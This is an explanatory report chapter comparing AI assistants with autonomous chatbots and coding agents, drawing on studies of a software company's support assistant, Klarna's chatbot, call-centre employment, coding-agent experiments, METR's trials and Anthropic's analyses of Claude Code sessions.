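Article 14 also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Such a warning could have helped the specialists who missed unmarked cancers in 2004. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the software's predictions too little weight, and a general warning against trusting it might have made them give those predictions even less.

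## Customer support: assistants for staff and chatbots that answer alone

A company that answers questions about refunds and passwords faces far fewer legal limits on automation than a hospital does. It can give its support staff an assistant that suggests replies, in which case a person approves every reply before the customer sees it. Or it can let a chatbot answer customers directly and pass the conversations it can't resolve to staff. A conversation the chatbot resolves alone is fully autonomous, even if other customers end up talking to a person.

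### Suggested replies at a software company

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant at a large company that sells business software. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and staff spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

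The company introduced the assistant mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT appeared. It ran on GPT-3, a far weaker model than those of 2026. The supplier had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best-performing staff. The assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, which staff could use, edit or ignore. It made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. On average, staff followed 38 percent of the suggestions.

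Staff received the tool at different times because the company had a limited budget and only two trainers to run the introductory sessions. On the average team, 5 percent of workers had it in October 2020 and 70 percent in January 2021. This let the researchers compare how results changed for workers who got the assistant and for those who did not yet have it. Their data cover 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. Managers chose who went first, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomized experiment. A pilot with about 50 workers assigned the tool at random and gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they used other workers for comparison.

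The assistant helped workers resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, up from 1.97 to about 2.27. Chats got shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed.

The gains went mostly to less skilled and newer staff. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and did slightly worse on quality. Newcomers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

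Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers to everyone else. After it arrived, weaker workers wrote more like stronger ones. Workers also seem to have learned from it. When software failures cut off its suggestions, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Only workers who had followed its advice closely showed this improvement. The failures were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

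The best workers had little to learn from advice based on their own habits, and some may have accepted an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, similarly found that weaker staff improved, while the top fifth received lower ratings and more of their customers had to contact support again. Companies might do better to make the tool optional for their best staff. The assistant also relies on these workers for good examples, and will have fewer new solutions to learn from if they increasingly copy its suggestions.

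Customers became almost 25 percent less likely to ask for a manager, from a baseline of about 6 percent of chats. The assistant therefore seems to have reduced the demand on senior staff's time as well as helped junior staff work faster.

The researchers roughly estimated that the company could have answered the same number of questions with 12 percent fewer hours of work. They could not see whether the company cut jobs. Better service might bring in more questions, since some customers who expect a long wait avoid contacting support.

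### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, used a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology to talk to customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to OpenAI, Klarna also claimed that the chatbot did as much work as 700 full-time staff and matched people on customer satisfaction, that repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent, and that customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. These were the companies' own figures, and both had reasons to publicise them. OpenAI sells the technology, and Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing (Fortune, 2024).

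The figure of 700 is a workload expressed as a number of jobs, not a count of people who left. If 700 people each worked 160 hours a month, each would have to handle about 20 conversations an hour, or one every three minutes, to get through 2.3 million in a month. Handling the same conversations one at a time, at 11 minutes each, would take about 2,600 people. Klarna presumably assumed that staff would handle several chats at once, or that customers would never have put some of the questions to a person.

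Klarna's staff totals also don't show how many support jobs the chatbot replaced. The company had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive's report on the filing for its share sale. In the filing, Klarna attributes the fall to a decision to reduce headcount and use AI. But more than half of the fall came in 2023, before Klarna announced the chatbot's first results. The totals also cover every department and leave out anyone who worked for a contractor.

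In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. He told Bloomberg that Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, adds that the new scheme then had only two workers. They worked remotely and logged in when needed, and Klarna hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas.

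The chatbot's workload kept growing, although news reports presented Klarna's return to hiring people as a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in the same article that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Klarna corrected part of that plan by hiring people again, but it kept the chatbot.

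Klarna reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen 49 percent since the end of 2022, while revenue had grown 104 percent. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expected headcount to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people left. About 20 percent leave each year, so Klarna would reach that number in two years if it replaced nobody, which means the plan still involves a good deal of hiring. Siemiatkowski thought jobs managing relationships with large retailers would last longest.

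### Conversations handled and jobs replaced

A chatbot that handles two-thirds of conversations can save much less than two-thirds of the staff's time. Suppose 67 of every 100 chats are simple and take 6 minutes each, while the other 33 take 21 minutes each. If the chatbot resolves all the simple ones, it saves only 37 percent of the staff's time. Cabot Bank's exceptions were likewise a small share of its checks but took a much larger share of the labour.

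This split makes satisfaction scores hard to compare. If the chatbot gets the simple questions and people get the rest, equal scores do not show that the two are equally good. Service on difficult questions could also be poor even when the scores are equal, which may explain why Klarna reported equal satisfaction in 2024 and admitted to lower quality in 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the chatbot handled routine questions well but struggled with cases that needed judgement or empathy, and that Klarna hired people for the more complex cases.

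A chatbot therefore needs a good way to pass customers to staff, even when it has wrongly treated a matter as closed. Letting customers ask for a person catches some of these failures, but it does not help a customer who believes a wrong answer about a late fee. The company also has to check a sample of cases that seem to have gone well, as in lending and fact-checking. Repeat enquiries are a useful but imperfect warning sign, because some dissatisfied customers give up instead of writing again.

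The effect on staff depends partly on whether the company has other work for them. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that could handle about 47 percent of enquiries. According to IBTimes UK, it kept about 8,500 jobs it might have cut and retrained many of the workers as interior design advisers. Klarna stopped hiring instead. Its chatbot handled a larger share of conversations, but that alone would not explain why the two companies made different choices.

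Few companies had cut support staff because of AI by late 2025. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), 55 percent of the 321 managers surveyed said they were serving more customers with about the same number of staff. Gartner presents this as AI making workers more efficient without replacing them, though some of these companies may have avoided hiring more staff.

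### A model of workers and experts

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) offer a theory of why an assistant and an autonomous system would benefit different people. People in their model differ only in their knowledge, z, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Those who know less become workers, who try each problem first, and those who know more become experts, who help with the problems workers can't solve.

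Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, whether or not the expert knows the answer. One expert can therefore support this many workers:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

For example, if workers can solve 75 percent of problems and answering a request takes an expert a fifth of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support 20 workers. If the expert can solve 95 percent of problems, this help raises the number solved from 15 of every 20 to 19. Knowledge is worth more in an expert's job because the expert can apply it to many people's problems.

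Suppose an AI system can also solve 75 percent of problems. If it can only assist, the least knowledgeable people benefit most. A beginner who could solve 10 percent of problems alone can solve 75 percent with the AI's advice and no longer needs a human expert. Computing power is plentiful in the model and has no other use, so the assistant costs nothing and the beginner keeps the whole gain. Experts benefit less because the AI's advice competes with theirs and the AI cannot do routine work for them.

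If the AI can also work alone, experts gain most. When a solved problem is worth 1, each copy of the AI produces 0.75 by itself, and a company can rent it for that amount. Twenty copies cost 15 and solve 19 problems with an expert's help, leaving 4 for the expert. Workers who know as much as the AI lose because they must compete with it at that price. Less knowledgeable workers also lose access to the best experts, who move to supervising AI. These workers gain overall only if the AI is good enough.

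Total output is higher when the AI can work alone because no computing power sits idle. Once everyone who needs an assistant has one, extra copies add nothing, but autonomous copies can work on problems that nobody would otherwise have tried. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments that restrict autonomy would reduce inequality but also lower total output.

This result assumes that there are always more problems than people and machines can handle, which also rules out unemployment. That assumption fits customer support poorly, because adding copies of a chatbot doesn't increase the number of questions customers ask. In an extension where work runs out, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. That version fits a support department better, though people who lose their jobs there may find work elsewhere in the economy.

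The results from the software company's assistant fit the model well. Beginners gained the most, the best workers gained little, and fewer customers asked for a manager, as one would expect if the AI was doing some of the experts' work. But Ide and Talamàs knew about these results and used the company as an example, so the match is not an independent test. The model also predicts earnings, whereas the study measured output. Managers thought the assistant might have raised some workers' bonuses, but warned that companies often raise targets when too many people meet them.

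Klarna is their example of an AI that works alone. They write that it "automated over 700 customer service agents", which goes further than Klarna's claim about equivalent work. The freeze on hiring support staff fits the prediction that routine workers lose. There is less support for the prediction that experts gain, because Klarna planned to recruit students and rural residents in 2025, who are not obviously experts.

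The model also leaves out the kind of failure that made Klarna hire people again. In the model, an AI worker that can't solve a problem passes it to an expert, so customers never receive a failed attempt presented as a solution. Real chatbots do make this mistake, and the harm could outweigh the extra output from letting them work alone.

### Call-centre jobs

Call-centre employment grew for more than a decade before it began to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell almost 4 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures cited by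 Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

Timing alone would be weak evidence that chatbots reduced call-centre employment, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in both grew at similar rates before ChatGPT. Since then, it has stalled or declined in call centres but kept growing in other office work, so a general slump in office work can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of chatbots that replace staff from that of assistants that let each person handle more customers.

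In the Philippines, where most of the software company's support staff worked, the call-centre workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. In August 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) described the outsourcing sector as still growing, despite OpenAI chief Sam Altman's prediction that customer support would be "totally gone".

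Global employment can fall while the Philippines gains jobs if companies are moving work there from richer countries. AI assistants may encourage such moves. In the software company's chats, the assistant made everyone's English more fluent, and it helped staff in the Philippines more than those in the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The same article cites research finding that an earlier AI tool, which translated eBay listings, raised international exports by 17.5 percent.

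Growth in the Philippines can therefore coincide with fewer jobs per customer worldwide. It also depends on companies continuing to use people for the conversations they move abroad, because a chatbot that can settle those conversations alone removes the reason to move them.

Call-centre workers who change jobs rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

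## Coding assistants and coding agents compared in experiments

Software developers, like support departments, can use AI as an assistant or as an agent. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while the developer makes the changes. A coding agent plans the work, edits the files, runs the program and tries again if something fails. In most studies, agents produce more code and take less of the developer's time. It is less clear whether the code is any better, or how much of it becomes software that people use.

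### One bug, two designs

Suppose users of a calendar program complain that their weekly reminders arrive an hour late after the clocks go forward. A developer with an assistant reads the complaint, searches the program for the code that schedules reminders, and asks about it in a chat window. The assistant replies that the code schedules each reminder 168 hours after the last, which is not exactly a week when the clocks change, and suggests a replacement. The developer reads the suggestion, decides it looks right and puts it in the file. The developer then runs the tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. One fails, so the developer copies the error message into the chat, reads the reply and edits the file again.

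A developer with an agent pastes in the complaint and asks for a fix. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It searches the files and plans a change.
2. It edits the code, often in several files.
3. It runs the tests and reads the output.
4. If a test fails, it uses the error message to revise the plan or the code, and runs the tests again.
5. It stops when the tests pass, when it gives up or when it needs an answer from the developer.

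This feedback from running the code separates agents from tools that answer once, according to the survey *AI Agentic Programming* (2025). But passing the tests shows only that the code does what the tests check. The reminders could still be wrong in countries that change their clocks on another date if no test covers that.

| Step | With an assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty code | Developer, who can ask for explanations | Agent |
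| Write the fix | Assistant suggests it and developer puts it in the file | Agent |
| Run the tests | Developer | Agent |
| Respond to a failed test | Developer, with new suggestions | Agent |
| Decide whether the fix is acceptable | Developer, at each suggestion | Developer, usually at the end |

The developer's last step can still take work. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a developer who gave a real bug report to the agent in Cursor, a popular code editor. The agent searched the code and attempted a fix, but wrote a test only when the developer asked for one. While reading the changes, the developer noticed that the agent had wrongly altered one function call, rejected that change, and then checked the other five.

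Agents also differ in when the developer checks their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls an agent synchronous if the developer follows its work in real time, and asynchronous if it works alone on a remote computer and then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone checks before merging it into the project. Both kinds are human-supervised, since the developer monitors the first and reviews the work of the second, although companies often advertise asynchronous agents as autonomous. Many products can work either way, and GitHub Copilot, which began as an assistant, now includes both kinds of agent.

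### Two controlled comparisons

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe in *Code with Me or for Me?* as the first controlled study of developers using coding agents. They recruited 20 students, most with at least three years of professional programming experience. All used GitHub Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot as an assistant and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tasks were to gather and analyse data from the web, add a feature to an existing program, or fix a bug in one. The researchers chose tasks that agents had failed to complete alone.

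The 20 participants solved 25 percent of the tasks correctly with the assistant (about five solutions) and 60 percent with the agent (about twelve). Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the developer's time with the assistant and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the agent's own working time, the agent's total was 27.9 minutes, so it saved the developer time but did not finish sooner.

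Part of the saving came from the agent installing the software needed to run the code. Participants using the assistant had to install it themselves, which took one of them about eight minutes.

The 12.5-minute figure probably understates developers' effort. It covers only the time between the agent stopping and the developer's next message taking effect, so time spent watching the agent work counted as idle. The time comparison is also based on very few successes with the assistant. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, but they also reported unfavorable results, including that 55 percent of participants understood the assistant's output better than the agent's and that many would still rather use Copilot.

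A newer experiment, *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), allows a cleaner comparison because both tools came from the same product. It gave 24 developers tasks that newcomers typically face when joining an existing project, and compared Copilot's Ask mode, which answers questions, with its Agent mode. The agent cut the average time per task by 61.7 percent and the workload that developers reported by 57.4 percent, but the code was not significantly more correct.

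Differences between the tasks may explain much of why one agent improved correctness without saving total time, while the other saved time without clearly improving correctness. Chen and colleagues chose hard problems and set a time limit, so a tool that did more of the work could help people finish tasks they would otherwise have failed. If most people can finish a task either way, a better tool mainly saves time. Appelt and Glauben's experiment had 24 people and could easily have missed a moderate change in correctness, so it does not show that the two modes were equally accurate.

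### Solving a problem in steps or handing it over whole

How developers use an agent may matter as much as having one. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in sessions of about an hour. They worked on 33 unresolved issues, including bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. A fix counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough to submit it, perhaps after more setup or testing.

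The developers succeeded with 55 percent of the issues, excluding four that they dropped for outside reasons. The final version of the study, *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, reports that developers who split the problem into parts and gave the agent one part at a time succeeded with 83 percent of their issues, compared with 38 percent for those who handed over the whole problem at once.

Working in steps took more effort, with an average of 11 messages to the agent per issue instead of seven, but it let developers catch a mistake before the agent built on it. A developer who received a complete but faulty solution first had to work out what the agent had done. Developers also succeeded more often when they wrote some code themselves (73 percent versus 36 percent) or told the agent something about the project that it could not see in the files (64 percent versus 29 percent).

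The developers chose their own approach, so the gap between 83 and 38 percent may partly reflect who they were or which issues they picked. One developer said he handed over self-contained problems whole and guided the agent through the more complex ones. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had the harder issues, which makes its lead more impressive. But developers who were making progress may have kept sending messages, while those who were stuck gave up.

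Stronger models have since made it safer to hand over larger tasks. But in interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues published in June 2026, developers working on important company software still usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks. One developer said these typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

### What happened in projects that adopted agents

Short experiments cannot show how agents affect a project over several months. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, looked for these effects in open-source repositories, the shared stores of a project's code and its history. (This is not the Agarwal who studied radiologists.) They treated each project as having adopted agents in the month of its first agent-written pull request, which they identified from traces such as the account name.

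Projects that adopt agents may already be growing, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar projects that had not adopted agents:

log(effect) = log(change among adopters) − log(change among similar projects)

For example, if the number of code changes rose by 65 percent among adopters and by 10 percent in similar projects, the estimated effect would be a 50 percent increase (1.65 ÷ 1.10 = 1.5). To find similar projects, the researchers estimated each project's chance of adopting an agent from its age and its recent and past activity. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that used the same programming language and had a similar estimated chance of adopting one.

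They also separated projects that had previously used an AI code editor, such as Cursor, from those that had not. The table gives the average effects. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. Automatic warnings come from software that scans code for likely faults, and complexity is a score for how hard the code's logic is to follow.

| Measure | No earlier sign of AI tools (401 projects) | Earlier use of an AI editor (167 projects) |
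|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | +1% (not significant) |
| Automatic warnings | +18% | +17% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +35% |

In projects with earlier AI use, commits rose by about a quarter around adoption but were about 24 percent below the expected level six months later. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu suggest that these projects had already gained what they could from AI, and that checking and combining changes now held them back. Code complexity still rose, so some projects appear to have ended up with code that was harder to maintain without producing more of it.

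Earlier use of AI may not explain the difference. The projects that had used AI editors were also much more popular, with a median of 367 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) compared with 68, and may have had stricter standards for accepting changes. The researchers detected earlier use from settings files, so some projects in the other group had probably used AI without leaving such files. Complexity in the projects with earlier AI use was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

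### Larger studies of companies and developers

Two company studies also suggest that agents may noticeably help people who already use AI. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that were using Cursor before its agent became the default way of working. Schulz (2025), in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, reports that these organisations merged 39 percent more pull requests after the change, relative to the trend in organisations without Cursor. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly. But Schulz was writing for Cursor's own website, and LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that the comparison covered only 24 organisations that used Cursor and eight that did not.

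Sarkar also found that senior developers accepted agents' code more often than juniors did, while juniors were more likely to accept Cursor's autocomplete suggestions. The customer-support assistant, by contrast, helped beginners most. Experienced developers may be better at describing tasks and judging the results, or the tasks they give agents may be clearer to begin with.

The other company is Microsoft, whose engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years. In early 2026, many of them gained access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compares the earliest adopters' output with a prediction of what they would have produced without the agents, based on the output of engineers who had never tried either one. Over nearly four months, the adopters merged 24 percent more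 pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. To check the method, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier, and correctly found no effect.

The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the newer tools may explain the contrast. They also followed a fixed group of engineers, so less enthusiastic people who adopted the tools later could not lower the average. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. Also, enthusiasts who adopt a tool in its first week may gain more than their colleagues would.

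Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by 36 percent after about six months. Synchronous agents raised developers' own commits by 109 percent, and asynchronous agents made further commits equal to 34 percent of the developer's earlier output.

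These figures average each developer's percentage gain, and the least active developers gained most. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by 11 percent. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy. Adopters of Docker, a programming tool without AI, were still making 23 percent more commits six months later, so some of the gain from agents may also come from developers adopting them at busy times.

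Much less of the gain reached users. Synchronous agents raised the number of lines changed by 741 percent and pull requests by 65 percent, but releases (new published versions of the software) by only 20 percent. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking the code and planning a release. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply a stage's output by no more than

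(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of code rises by 1 percent, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If θ is one half, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent. This limit applies when σ is below 1, but not if agents also take over the later stages.

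### METR's trials

The best-known evidence against AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a randomized trial that METR, a research organisation, ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

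Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. This error is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the slowdown would occur elsewhere, because the developers knew their large, demanding projects unusually well and the tools were improving quickly. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it provides little evidence about whether agents are better than assistants.

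METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

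This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take an hour with or without AI, while the other half take two hours without it and 30 minutes with it. AI then halves the total time. But if the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the experiment will show no time savings.

In the raw results METR (2026) published in February, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4 percent less for the new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It also thought the estimates were probably too low, although selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

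A later analysis of the same data by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is compatible with this. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If developers also expected substantial help on the tasks they held back, leaving them out lowered the average speedup, but no reanalysis can recover how long those tasks would have taken.

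METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, though people who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

### What time per task leaves out

Even an accurate measure of time per task omits later work on the code, which may stay in use for years. If an agent saves 30 minutes on a feature but leaves code that makes each later change take five minutes longer, the saving is gone after six changes. The rise in complexity that Agarwal, He and Vasilescu found makes this a concern, although they did not measure how much time the added complexity took. The steady rate of reversed changes at Cursor's customers is only partly reassuring, because developers usually reverse code that breaks something, not code that is merely hard to follow.

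Developers may also finish a task without understanding the solution. Chen and colleagues found that participants wanted to know why the agent had made its changes, and one was surprised to receive ten new files. Appelt and Glauben saw developers shift from actively collaborating to passively supervising, and worried that they would lose skills. A developer who does not know how the calendar program now schedules reminders will take longer to fix its next bug, but that extra time will be counted as part of a different task.

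Another omission makes agents look worse than they are. A developer can start one agent and work on something else, or start a second agent, while the first is busy. Suppose each task needs a minutes of the developer's attention and g minutes of the agent's work. A developer who runs n agents can then finish, per minute, at most

min(n/(a + g), 1/a)

tasks. With the times that Chen and colleagues measured, a is 12.5 and g is 15.4. One agent at a time allows about two tasks an hour, which is slightly slower than the assistant. Two agents allow about four, and a third adds little because the developer has no attention left to give it. Switching between tasks has a cost that the formula ignores, so the real gain would be smaller.

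Several developers in METR's second trial worked this way and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, including how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI. Some chose different types of tasks when they had agents. Comparing times for the same task leaves out the value of work that a developer would not otherwise have attempted.

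## Who decides what when developers work with coding agents

Experiments that time developers measure how much work an agent takes over, but not which decisions the developer gives up. Records of working sessions suggest that people mostly decide what the agent should do and let it work out how. People who know their subject well also seem to get more from each instruction. This may make training harder, because beginners used to gain that knowledge by doing work they can now give to an agent.

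### Planning and execution

In the calendar program from the previous section, someone has to decide whether a 9 a.m. reminder should still arrive at 9 a.m. after the clocks change. This is a planning decision, because it settles what the program should do. Choosing which file to edit is an execution decision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or the agent had made each one. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution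 decisions.

These percentages weight all decisions equally, although one choice about how reminders should behave may matter more than twenty about the code. What counts as execution is also debatable. The researchers included the choice of programming language, which can constrain a project for years.

A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a test, after each prompt. That number was about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

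Independent researchers saw a similar division on a much smaller scale. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Of the 11 developers they watched building or changing features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish a plan he had written. The developers also gave the agent little to do at a time, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt across all 13. Two had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once.

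One reason for developers to do the planning themselves is that a design is harder to check than code. Lalit Maganti, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), lost weeks to software designs that had seemed productive when explored with an AI tool. Maganti's explanation is that developers can compile code and run its tests but have no such check for a design. Developers disagree about delegating planning, however. Huang and colleagues counted 23 survey responses describing agents as unsuitable for high-level planning and 13 describing them as suitable, even though they had recruited people active in AI-related projects. Some of the 13 may have referred to discussing a design with the agent rather than handing it over.

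### Do experts get more from an agent?

Anthropic also had the model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model looked at how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. Because the rating applies to the task rather than the person, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written code can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce.

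A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's about 12. Much of this gap came from other differences between novices and experts. When the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model, each step up the expertise scale brought only 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent more over the four steps from novice to expert.

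Users with more expertise also had better results. In the study, a session counts as a verified success if the model judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Many users stop without leaving evidence, so the low rates do not mean that most sessions failed. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 91 to 92 percent.

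The difference was larger when something went wrong. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices gave up on 19 percent without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Managers had a slightly higher rate than the software group, perhaps only because they are more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied.

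None of this proves that expertise causes success. The same kind of AI model rated both from the same transcript, and the two ratings partly depend on the same behaviour. Suppose two people get an identical, correct fix for the calendar, but only one asks the agent to run the tests, which pass. The request makes that person look more expert, and the passing tests make the session a verified success. Partial success did not require such evidence and still rose with expertise, so this overlap probably does not explain the whole pattern. But a session that goes smoothly may also give users more chances to sound knowledgeable.

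The researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, value, month and subject, and separated software workers from others. They could not control for some factors, such as a user's patience, and did not know whether anyone used the code afterwards. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from evidence that people in any profession can use it. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity. People make few decisions during such runs, so the share of decisions people make across all use of Claude Code is probably lower than these figures suggest.

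Outsiders can check some of this with public records. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions from several coding agents, covered 707 projects by September 2026. In one of its examples, the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of this collection with other public logs, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Developers who publish their sessions may not be typical, but other researchers can read the transcripts and dispute the ratings.

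Studies of other AI tools disagree about who benefits most. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some that found AI helped less experienced workers most, some that found it helped experts most, and some that found it slowed experts down. A customer-support assistant can help beginners by suggesting good answers, but a coding agent has to build what the user asks for, so a vague or mistaken request probably does more damage.

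### Interruptions and questions

Experienced users also supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

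Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. For the same reason, a higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users correct the agent more often overall. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and some new users may not have discovered that they can change the default and let the agent act without asking for approval. Even experienced users interrupted the agent in fewer than one turn in ten.

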